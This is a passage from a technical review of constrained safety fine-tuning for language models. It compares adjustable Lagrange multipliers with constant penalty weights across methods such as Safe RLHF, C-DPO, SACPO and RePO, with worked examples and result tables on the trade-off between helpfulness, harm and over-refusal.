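Using GPT-4 as the judge also complicates the comparison. Its instructions for judging harmlessness stated that a response which is already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information", so the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, later used GPT-4 to rate a range of models on safety-sensitive questions, and found that helpfulness and harmlessness ratings rose together with no clear frontier. They suspect that GPT-4 rates safer models as more helpful on such questions. GPT-4's ratings must have captured some of the trade-off in the earlier comparison, because the highest weights did lose helpfulness there, but they may have understated how much helpfulness is lost when a model refuses.

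The constrained model may well have been the best of the eight, but it is much less clear that the adjustable multiplier was the reason. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images and text, does not settle the question. It reports a better balance than several baselines that optimise a single objective, but these are easier to beat than a baseline that optimises both objectives with a well-chosen fixed weight.

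### Constrained direct preference optimisation

An adjustable multiplier could save the search for a good constant weight, even if a constant weight can do as well. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) use one this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, C-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without reinforcement learning.

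C-DPO starts with a value of λ and uses existing reward and cost models to compute R − λC for both responses in each of 15,000 pairs. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one. Suppose response A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. A scores higher when λ is below 0.4, and B when it is above. After a round of DPO on these labels, the new model writes four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and their average cost determines whether λ goes up or down. The algorithm then relabels the pairs with the new λ and trains again. At the end, it keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

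With a limit of 0, λ started at 0.5 and settled around 0.4. Liu and colleagues then scored several models on 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The paper correctly claims that C-DPO gets much higher reward than Beaver-v1 under the same safety constraint, but the two models have different costs. C-DPO at λ = 0.4 only just meets the limit, while Beaver-v1 is more than 11 units below it. C-DPO at λ = 1 is the fairer comparison. It has 2.5 points more reward than Beaver-v1 and about 2 units more cost, so neither model dominates the other.

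C-DPO probably has the better curve. Going from λ = 0.4 to λ = 1 lowered its cost by 8.9 units and its reward by only 1.4 points. Its reward would have to fall more than seven times as fast over the next 2 units of cost reduction for it to do no better than Beaver-v1 at the same cost. But the two started from different models, C-DPO from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same family of safety data and Beaver-v1 from the older Alpaca-7B. Liu and colleagues also used a single random seed and scored the models with the same reward and cost models that had labelled C-DPO's training pairs.

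More important for the dispute, C-DPO trains each model at a single value of the multiplier λ and changes λ only between runs, as a search procedure. The winning model therefore has a constant weight of 0.4, so if C-DPO beats Beaver-v1, the result favors a constant weight over an adjustable one.

Beaver-v1's score poses another problem for the original argument. Its cost limit in training was 0, and a multiplier that falls once the limit is met should let the model use up its allowance of cost to become more helpful. Its average cost of −11.64 suggests it left most of the allowance unused. The test prompts may have been easier than the training prompts, though, so this isn't conclusive.

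Du and colleagues took the idea further with a method that avoids training separate reward and cost models. They first use DPO to train a model for helpfulness alone, π_r. They then train the final model, π, on harmlessness comparisons, treating the cost of a response as

C(x, y) = (β/λ) · ln(π_r(y | x) / π(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

A response therefore has a higher cost the more the final model lowers its probability relative to the helpful-only model. Training adjusts π until these implied costs predict which of two responses annotators found more harmful. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

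The paper proves that a version of the algorithm with an adjustable multiplier gets close to the best model within the limit, given enough rounds and data that cover enough of the possible responses. This proof gives no reason to expect results beyond the frontier. In the experiments, the main version holds the multiplier λ constant at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These models did worse on safety prompts than Beaver-v3, which had been through three rounds of fresh data and reinforcement learning, but better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

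Du and colleagues also trained the λ = 2 model for 20 more steps with an adjustable λ and an outside cost model, and they report a large improvement. They don't report the obvious control, which is 20 more steps at a constant weight. Their scores also conflict with the claim. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the constant weight of 3 has a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60. The adjustable version, at the limit they chose for it, has a reward of −9.96 and a cost of 3.05, which is far worse on both. Either a table contains an error or the runs differed in some way that they don't report.

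### Whether the movement itself matters

A defender of adjustable multipliers can still say that the path matters: a weight that changes during training may lead to a different model from any constant weight. With ideal training, it is hard to see how this would help. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in each round measured the distance from the previous round's model. By the closed form given earlier, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp((R − λC)/β), up to rescaling. If the reward and cost models had stayed the same for three rounds, the combined factor would be

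exp((3R − (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)C)/β).

A single run with a constant weight equal to the average of the three multipliers, and a third of the KL penalty, gives exactly the same model. Dividing by 1 + λ changes how the multipliers are averaged, but a single constant weight still gives the same model.

Real training stops early and learns only from responses that the model writes, so the path the multiplier takes could matter in practice. That path could also do harm if the multiplier overshoots and causes lasting refusals. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace such overshoots to the usual update, which only accumulates past violations. They add terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

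*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of benign requests, each with its own multiplier. A separate language model judged responses to about 1,000 adversarial prompts and 100 benign ones.

Without limits, 12.2% of responses to adversarial prompts were harmful. With both limits at 10%, the figure was 7.6%. The multiplier on harm rose to 2.0 during that run and settled at 1.42. Han trained two more models with the weight on harm fixed at those values. The weight of 2 gave 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the constrained run, while the weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, no real improvement over no penalty. Han concludes that the right constant weight can reach the same point, and that the constrained run identifies the right one.

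At first sight, the failure at 1.42 supports the view that the path matters, since a constant weight equal to the final multiplier didn't reproduce the result. But the multiplier had been higher earlier in the run, and its average was 1.60. Han also repeated the constrained run with two other random seeds. Sorting all five runs by their average weight on harm gives a fairly simple picture:

| Average weight on harm | Type of weight | Harm without limits | Harm with the penalty | Reduction in points |
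|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | adjustable | 10.0% | 9.8% | 0.2 |
| 1.42 | constant | 12.2% | 12.0% | 0.2 |
| 1.60 | adjustable | 12.2% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| 2.00 | constant | 12.2% | 8.1% | 4.1 |
| 2.36 | adjustable | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.7 |

The reduction depends on the average size of the weight, and adjusting the weight during training had no visible added benefit. Five runs are too few for a firm conclusion. The constrained runs ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% harm with identical settings, which is wider than the gap between the two constant weights, each of which had only one run. Because of this variation, the single constrained point in Dai and colleagues' plot should also be read with caution.

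A stricter limit of 5% reduced harm to 6.5%, lower than with the constant weight of 2. But the multiplier had reached 3.78 by then, and Han didn't try a constant weight that high. Refusals of benign requests stayed between 2% and 5% in all of these runs. With 100 benign prompts, that is a difference of three responses, which is too small to show which kind of weight leads to more over-refusal.

The practical case for an adjustable multiplier is stronger. A good constant weight may stop working when the cost signal changes. With a different scoring model, Han's weight of 2 gave a harm rate of 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for a constrained run whose scores had been corrected to match judged rates. Without that correction, the constrained run did worse than the constant weight, at 12.7%, so the multiplier's advantage depends on accurate scores.

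The search also grows quickly when there are several limits. Trying seven weights for one limit takes seven runs, but trying every combination for three limits takes 343. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with three safety limits, covering collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The multiplier for staying on the road rose first, and the one for collisions became dominant later, when collisions were the bigger problem. In real scenes, the constrained model scored 0.774 on the benchmark's overall measure, compared with 0.623 for the better of two models trained with constant weights and the same method of combining the signals.

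Even there, the constrained model was safer but made less progress along its route (0.796 against 0.890), so it wasn't better on both measures. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, one equal and one based on the starting model's behaviour, while Dai and colleagues tried seven.

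## The view that a limit only selects a point on the same frontier

Han's results suggested that a well-chosen constant weight can match an adjustable multiplier, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If training always finds the best possible model, then for any cost limit that some model can meet with room to spare, some constant weight produces exactly the same model. Helpfulness, harm and the number of harmless requests refused would therefore also be the same. On this view, a stricter limit only moves the model along a fixed trade-off curve, and a different rule for setting the multiplier can't remove the refusals that occur under strict limits.

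### Why one constant weight is enough

Suppose a coin flip decides, for each prompt, which of two different models responds. The average reward and cost of this mix are exactly halfway between those of the two models, because both averages are linear in the response probabilities. The mix's KL penalty is lower than halfway. Let F be the average reward minus the KL penalty, E[R] − β·KL. The mix then has a higher F than the average of the two models' F values, so F is strictly concave.

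Now let V(d) be the highest F that any model can reach with an average cost of d or less. Because models can mix, V at a limit halfway between two others is at least the average of V at those two limits. The graph of V against d therefore never bends upwards, and at any point on it one can draw a straight line that touches the graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line λ*. No model lies above the line, so for every model π

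F(π) ≤ V(d) + λ*·(E[C] − d),

which rearranges to

F(π) − λ*·E[C] ≤ V(d) − λ*·d.

The left side is the fixed-weight objective with ν = λ*. The best model within the limit has a score equal to the right side, because either its cost equals d or the limit makes no difference and λ* is zero. No model has a higher fixed-weight score, and because F is strictly concave, no other model ties with it. Perfect training with the constant weight λ* therefore gives the constrained solution.

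The converse doesn't need concavity. If training with a constant weight gives a model whose average cost is c, that model also solves the constrained problem with c as the limit. Any other model with a higher F at an average cost of c or less would also have a higher fixed-weight score, which is impossible because training maximized that score.

The "room to spare" is called Slater's condition, and it keeps λ* finite. In the example of the parent asking about cleaning products, a refusal has a cost of −4, so only a model that always refuses can meet a limit of −4. With a KL penalty, no finite weight removes the last few answers. For less extreme limits, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, bound λ* using any model that is safely within the limit, such as one that always refuses. λ* is at most the gap in F between the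 best allowed model and this safe one, divided by the safe model's room below the limit. In the example with β at 1 and a limit of −3, the bound is 2.0 and the true λ* is 1.63. A developer could use such a bound to cap the multiplier, but the cap mustn't be too low, because *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves its version of the equivalence only for a range of multipliers that includes an optimal one.

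A stricter limit requires an equal or larger weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives how quickly the average cost falls as the weight λ grows: a small increase in λ lowers it by Var(C)/β times the increase, where Var(C) is the variance in cost among the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Variance can't be negative, so increasing λ never raises the average cost. The table shows the constant weight that matches each limit in the cleaning-products example, with β = 1 and a starting model that gives the three replies equally often.

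| Limit on average cost | Matching constant weight | Full answers | Careful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| −2 | 1.27 | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| −3 | 1.63 | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| −3.5 | 1.90 | 1% | 15% | 84% |

Fine-tuning on single responses is an easy case of an older, more general result. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that take a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation the agent faces next. Average reward is not concave in the policy in this setting, so the argument above doesn't carry over directly. The proof instead uses how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action. These frequencies can mix as models do above, and average reward and cost are linear in them. The duality gap, the difference between the best value under the limit and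 the value that the best multiplier gives, is therefore zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that limits and weights "trace the same Pareto front", another name for the frontier. They still prefer limits, because a limit specifies the cost directly, while it is hard to tell in advance what cost a given weight will lead to. This argument is about convenience and is compatible with everything in this section.

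The two runs also need the same KL penalty. It is unclear from Dai and colleagues' paper whether they used the 1 + λ scaling only in their constrained runs. If they did, their constant-weight runs produced a different curve for a reason unrelated to the adjustable multiplier.

### What a coarse set of weights can miss

Without the KL penalty, F is linear and models can tie, which makes constant weights look worse than they are. In the cleaning-products example, a weight of 1 gives all careful answers and a weight of 2 gives all refusals, while a limit of −3 gives one-third careful answers and two-thirds refusals. No constant weight uniquely selects that mix. At λ* = 4/3, careful answers, refusals and every mix of the two have the same score, so training could end at any of them. At any other weight, one of the pure strategies scores higher than the mix.

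Suppose a researcher tried Dai and colleagues' seven weights on this example. A weight of 0.01 would give full answers, 0.5 would leave full and careful answers tied, 1 would give careful answers, and the other four would give refusals. The constrained model would fall alone in the wide gap between the careful model and the refusing one, so it could easily look like something that constant weights can't achieve.

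But the constrained model doesn't dominate any of the three. It lies on the straight line between the careful model and the refusing one, so a developer could match its results by sending a random third of the prompts to the first and the rest to the second. Few developers would want this mixture, since whether a parent got an answer would depend on chance.

Researchers use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that a constant weight will solve the constrained problem. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that makes no random choices, while a constrained problem may need randomness. The constant-weight and constrained solutions are nearly the same only when the limit is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, where one signal dominates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained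 MDPs* (2023) gives an example much like the mix above, in which the best policy chooses an action with probability two-thirds.

Wachi and colleagues repeat the warning for language models, where it is much weaker because their KL penalty rules out ties. The right constant weight then gives the right mix, and their main theorem depends on this. The warning still applies in one way, because a weight chosen without regard to the limit will usually solve the problem for a different limit.

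The weight must be more accurate when β is small, because refusals then rise more abruptly with λ. With β at 1 and a limit of −3, an error of 0.05 in the weight changes the refusal rate from 69% to 65% or 72%. With β at 0.1, the weight for the same limit is about 1.36, and the same error gives a refusal rate of 33% or 91%. A set of weights like 1, 2 and 5 would almost certainly miss the right value, but a finer set would reach the same model.

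### One objective after the other

Because of this equivalence, a developer can train for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The factor exp((R − λC)/β) in the formula for the best model is the product of exp(R/β) and exp(−λC/β), so the developer can apply the first factor, save the model, and apply the second factor to the saved model. Wachi and colleagues, who call this method SACPO, prove that with λ = λ* the result is the constrained optimum. The second step is ordinary safety fine-tuning that starts from the helpful model and uses a KL coefficient of β/λ*. The proof needs the usual KL divergence, because other measures of distance from the starting model don't split into a product this way.

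In theory, it doesn't matter whether a model is trained for reward or safety first. In the cleaning-products example with β and λ both at 1, training for reward first gives 73% full answers, 27% careful answers and 0.5% refusals. The safety step then changes this to 21%, 58% and 21%. Training for safety first gives a model that refuses 95% of the time, and the reward step then brings it to the same mix. In practice, the reward step may not undo the refusals so easily, since refusals can persist when a model learns from its own responses.

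Wachi and colleagues avoided that problem by using DPO and a related method, both of which learn from a fixed dataset. They found that the two orders mostly gave similar results. One model trained for safety first did noticeably worse, which they suggest might be due to limits on what the model can represent or to imperfect optimisation.

The penalty settings may be a simpler explanation for the poor result. They set β to 0.1 when helpfulness came first and to 0.01 when safety came first, and varied the penalty in the second step. If β is the penalty for the first step, as their description suggests, the poor result came from a penalty of 0.01 in both steps. The runs in the other order never used that combination, so the theorem doesn't predict a match.

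They advise against updating λ during training, because each update needs an estimate of the model's performance and those estimates are noisy. They suggest instead training one model for helpfulness only and a second with a deliberately excessive λ, then averaging the two models' parameters. The developer picks the proportion by testing a few values, which takes much less compute than training a new model for each λ. The result only approximates the best model at λ*, because averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging response probabilities.

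SACPO's models beat Dai and colleagues' on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is some evidence against the view that constant weights are inadequate, but SACPO also replaced reinforcement learning with preference optimisation, which may explain the difference.

### Computing the weight before training

If a constant weight is enough, what remains is to find it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do so before training begins. They substitute the formula for the best model into the Lagrangian, which leaves a function of λ alone. Written for a cost limit d, it is

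D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_y[ exp((R − λ(C − d))/β) ] ],

where E_x averages over prompts and E_y averages over the starting model's responses to each prompt. The developer can therefore collect and score those responses once, and then work out the effect of any λ without training anything. The slope of D is the limit minus the average cost that the best model would have at that λ. A negative slope means that the cost is still too high and λ should increase. D is convex, so following the slope leads to λ*, and a single training run at that weight completes the method.

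To test the predictions, they started from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Dai and colleagues and used the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, chose eight targets for how much safer the model should become, and computed a weight for each target. They then trained models with those weights. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their targets. This is good evidence that real fine-tuning can follow the theoretical curve quite closely. Training models with an adjustable multiplier for the same eight targets would have tested the equivalence directly.

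They did include Beaver-v1 in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Models trained at constant weights were the safest of those tested at any given level of helpfulness. This comparison is fairer than the one between C-DPO and Beaver-v1 because Beaver-v1 began from the same model. But Beaver-v1 contributes only one point, and the training algorithms again differed.

The method tends to choose too large a weight when there are fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, and the error is worst for strict limits. This is probably because the formula can only reweight responses in the sample. Suppose the starting model gives a very safe response 1% of the time. With 128 responses per prompt, about 28% of prompts will have no such response in the sample, and with 16, 85% will have none. Because of this sampling error, the calculation needs a larger λ to bring the average cost down, and a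 model trained at that λ will refuse more often than the limit requires, even though the theory is right.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same function without changing the model's parameters. Its method, LARA, finds λ* by binary search, which works because the cost never rises as λ increases. It then uses this weight in best-of-N selection, where the model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest R − λC. In tests on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, weights below λ* exceeded the cost limit, while weights above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

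For the smaller Llama model, λ* was 0.6. Increasing the weight to a constant 2, as a cautious developer might, made responses to 1,024 test prompts only marginally safer and clearly less helpful, according to separate reward and cost models.

The theory doesn't fit best-of-N selection exactly, because the optimal model in the formula shifts probabilities gradually, while best-of-N always takes the top-scoring response. N determines how strongly the selection favours high scores, and β has no effect once λ is set. The close agreement with the limit is therefore partly an empirical finding. GPT-4o mini, as a second judge, hardly distinguished between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality.

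A model trained with Dai and colleagues' method had the best overall trade-off in both kinds of evaluation. Because the comparison is between fine-tuning and best-of-N selection, it does not show that the adjustable multiplier helped. Fine-tuning can make good responses more common, which best-of-N cannot do because it only chooses among the original model's responses.

### Where the equality can fail

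The argument assumes that a model can represent any set of response probabilities. A real model has a finite number of parameters, so it may not be able to represent the best mix of two models. Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is then no longer zero but is still bounded. The bound is proportional to how badly the parameters approximate the ideal policy. It also grows with the multiplier, so it is loosest for strict limits, where over-refusal is worst.

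They illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal, using either a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. When groups of neighbouring squares had to share a single decision, the gap grew, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn a successful route. Language models are much more flexible and can easily give a careful answer to some fraction of similar prompts and refuse the others, so the gap is probably small. But training a model on one prompt also changes its behaviour on others, and nobody has measured the gap for a language model under a strict limit.

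A failure of the equality doesn't necessarily favour the adjustable multiplier. Suppose a model has to give every parent the same kind of reply, and add a fourth option that refers the parent to the product labels and a poison centre, with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of −2.5. Under a limit of −2, this referral is the best reply available, because careful answers exceed the cost limit and refusals are less helpful. But the careful answer scores higher than the referral whenever λ is below about 1.47, and the refusal does whenever λ is above 1.2, so no constant weight would select the referral.

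An adjustable multiplier would also fail to settle on the referral, since at each step it trains on R − λC for the current λ. It would push the model towards careful answers when λ is low and towards refusals when λ is high. The rectified penalty of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* could lead the model to the referral. Careful answers exceed the limit by 1 and referrals don't exceed it, so any weight above 2.2 gives the referral the highest score. A different penalty is therefore the remedy if strict limits do expose gaps of this kind.

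*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the equality fails for another reason. It is uncertain how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the agent has to do well in the worst case within a range of possibilities. The duality gap is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single possibility. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary fine-tuning, because that averages over a known set of prompts, but it might arise for a developer who wants a limit to hold in long conversations, whatever the user says next.

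Unfinished training is a more common problem. In the two-bridge experiment, the gap effectively vanished when Paternain and colleagues computed the best route exactly for each multiplier. When they instead took a single training step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Their theory guarantees only that such a run ends up near the best value, so the multiplier's path could still affect the result.

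How the optimiser works can also change the effect of a constant weight. In another grid-world experiment, Girgis and colleagues tried nine weights between 0 and 1 on a penalty for stepping in lava. Their training method compares each attempt with a group of others and rescales the scores within the group. When they added the penalty to the reward before rescaling, a weight of only 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. When they rescaled reward and penalty separately and then applied the weight, the agent reached its goal more often and the results varied less between runs.

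The rescaling probably explains this. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the attempts differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the spread of the scores then makes a difference of 0.01 count as much as a difference of 1, so the weight has no effect. A researcher who used this setup as the fixed-weight baseline would find that nearly every weight led to extreme caution, and could wrongly blame constant weights in general.

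The last problem affects only adjustable multipliers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that the standard method of updating the model and λ together may never settle. Each reacts to changes in the other, so they can circle the solution without reaching it. In the simplest mathematical version, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the model and λ affect each other. This factor is always above 1, so the distance keeps growing, by about 17% per step when ασ is 0.6.

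Standard theory guarantees only that the average over the whole training run approaches the solution, but a developer releases the last model. Suppose a run alternates between a model that gives careful answers, at a cost of −1, and one that always refuses, at a cost of −4. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of −2, but the released model either breaks the limit or refuses everything, depending on when training stops.

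The paper's remedy is an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next change by using twice the current excess over the limit minus the previous excess, rather than the current excess alone. If the excess has just fallen from 2 to 1, the result is zero, so λ stops rising before the model reaches the limit. Over a run, these updates add up so that λ depends on the current excess as well as on past ones, much like one of the terms that Stooke and colleagues introduced. The paper proves that the last model then converges to the solution if the model can represent any probabilities. With a real network, it converges to somewhere near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

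A toy problem with two responses shows the difference. One response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The limit allows the first response at most 30% of the time, which is how often the starting model already gives it, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged. The standard method oscillated without settling, while the optimistic method converged.

A constant weight of 1 would solve this problem immediately, because both responses would have the same penalised score and training would leave the model unchanged. But the weight would have to be accurate. With the paper's β of 0.05, a weight of 0.9 would raise the first response's share to 76%, and a weight of 1.1 would cut it to about 5%.

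The researchers also compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, where the optimistic version ended with higher reward and better safety. They chose a step size of 0.5 for λ to make the standard method unstable, whereas Dai and colleagues used at most 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that oscillation can damage a language model, but not that it affected the Beaver models. The researchers did not include a run at a constant weight, which would have had no multiplier to oscillate.

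## The view that limits should bind each response

The theorems that equate a cost limit with a constant weight all apply to limits on average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* objects to averaging. In its example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation" and argues that it leaves a model too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

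A per-response limit rules this out, because the second response breaks the limit however harmless the first one is. It also removes one reason to refuse harmless requests. In the earlier example with attacks among the prompts, the model refused most harmless questions to offset its answers to attackers, which would not work under a per-response limit.

Under an average limit, the best model incurs cost wherever that gains the most reward, which may well be on harmful prompts. Better training won't prevent this offsetting, so a developer who doesn't want it has to change the limit.

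There is good evidence that trained models can be safer overall but still unsafe in particular categories of harm. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tested the Beaver models and Wachi and colleagues' SACPO model on 4,488 adversarial prompts, 68 for each of 66 categories of harm. The models were safer overall than the model they were all trained from, but most still did badly in some categories, especially adult content. Only Beaver-v2 was reasonably safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the starting model.

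### A penalty that ignores safe responses

The proposed method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), which is zero for a safe response and equal to the cost for an unsafe one. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if every response is safe. In the two-prompt case it is 2.5, so the model fails. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rectifies the cost only after averaging, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

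This greatly changes the cleaning-products example. The table compares the three replies' scores under the ordinary penalty, R − λC, and under RePO's, R − λ·max(C, 0).

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Ordinary penalty, λ = 2 | RePO's penalty, λ = 2 | RePO's penalty, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −26 |
| Careful answer | 3 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

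With RePO's penalty, the careful answer scores highest for any λ above 1, and the refusal never does. If β is 1 and the starting model gives the three replies equally often, refusals stay below 2% no matter how large λ is.

RePO can't just rectify the cost signal, because it uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response is than expected, and a response can be better than expected and still unsafe. It therefore separates the safe and unsafe responses in each batch. The update depends on reward alone for safe responses and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones. After each step, λ increases by a learning rate times the batch average of max(C, 0). That average is never negative, so λ never falls, and only a cap limits it.

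The multiplier λ has surprisingly little influence here, even though it never falls and so might be expected to cause runaway refusals. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight on cost below 1, while reward keeps its full weight on safe responses. In the Alpaca-7B run, λ could range from 1 to 15 and the researchers scaled reward by 0.1. Over that range, the weight on cost for unsafe responses, relative to the weight on reward for safe ones, only rises from 5 to about 9.4. A constant weight on the rectified cost might have done nearly as well, but the RePO paper doesn't include that run.

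### Results on two starting models

The researchers compared RePO with SACPO and with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. They scored responses with the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models and separately asked GPT-4o to judge safety, mostly on other prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
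| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

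On Alpaca-7B, RePO dominates both alternatives. On Llama3.2-3B, it dominates Safe RLHF, but SACPO kept much more reward and was far less safe, so neither SACPO nor RePO dominates the other. SACPO's average cost of 4.12 also exceeds the average limit of 0. The researchers reused the penalty settings from Wachi and colleagues' work on Alpaca, so this result is weak evidence of what a well-chosen average limit could achieve on Llama.

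The Safe RLHF rows show safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average. On Alpaca-7B the average cost is 12.5 units below the limit, yet more than 9% of responses are unsafe. A separate experiment tracked this effect during training, using prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe with Safe RLHF, while only a few unsafe responses remained with RePO.

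It is harder to tell how much of RePO's advantage comes from rectification. The paper treats the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation of the rectified penalty, but the researchers downloaded the Alpaca baselines. On Llama they trained Safe RLHF themselves, with a learning rate less than half of RePO's. They also kept Safe RLHF's multiplier at 1 or higher, so training kept penalising cost after the average had met the limit. This continued penalty might explain part of the lost reward, and a multiplier that could fall to zero would have avoided it.

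RePO's average costs are also oddly low for a method that doesn't reward costs below zero. Many of the test prompts are requests for something harmful, so the safe responses may be mostly refusals. In one published example, the prompt is a request for a baseball player's home address. Safe RLHF's model declines in a sentence, while RePO's Alpaca model declines at great length, with advice on following the team on social media. Refusing is right in this case, but the example suggests that a model can get a higher reward score without refusing less often.

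The appendix reports results for five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts but gives no refusal rates for benign ones. The closest it comes to testing over-refusal is a set of 40 instructions on controversial topics, and GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, not for whether the model answered. The experiments therefore support the complaint that average limits allow unsafe responses, but don't test whether these limits also make other responses too restrictive.

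### Flipping preference pairs

SafeDPO aims to enforce a limit on each response without a cost model or an adjustable multiplier. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *BSO*, it trains on pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses their ranking. It then applies ordinary DPO, but in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the safe one has to win by a set margin.

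Suppose annotators rank the replies about cleaning products by helpfulness alone, with the full answer first, the careful answer second and the refusal last. The full answer is unsafe, so SafeDPO reverses the preference in both pairs that contain it. It leaves the pair of careful answer and refusal unchanged because both are safe, so the model still learns to prefer the careful answer, even if the refusal is safer.

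The objective R − M·s links flipping preference pairs to a per-response limit. Here R is the reward, s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and M is a constant penalty. As M grows, the best model's probability of giving an unsafe response goes to zero, while the relative probabilities of safe responses stay the same. When M is large enough, an unsafe response always scores below a safe one, and flipping pairs that prefer the unsafe response puts this ordering into the data. Nguyen and colleagues' version also drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, since the best model would almost never give either.

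In theory, then, a very large M shouldn't suppress safe answers, but in practice it might. Nguyen and colleagues tested penalties from 5 to 50 on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, using their own method, which includes SafeDPO as a special case. Small penalties barely improved harmlessness, and 30 gave the best balance. At 40 and above, helpfulness fell without any further gain in harmlessness. They attribute this to the model avoiding risky responses too much. That is plausible, but they measured a reward score and the share of harmless responses and didn't count refusals.

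### A limit for each training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses over-refusal most directly, using supervised fine-tuning. It sets a minimum probability of a standard refusal on every unsafe training prompt and a maximum on every safe one. Within those limits, the model is trained to stay as close as possible to a helpful starting model on ordinary instructions. Training needs no reward or cost model.

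Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model breaks that example's limit and falls once the model meets it with room to spare. The method also adds a squared penalty on violations, because the ordinary Lagrangian can miss the constrained solution in a real network. The multipliers add only one number per example.

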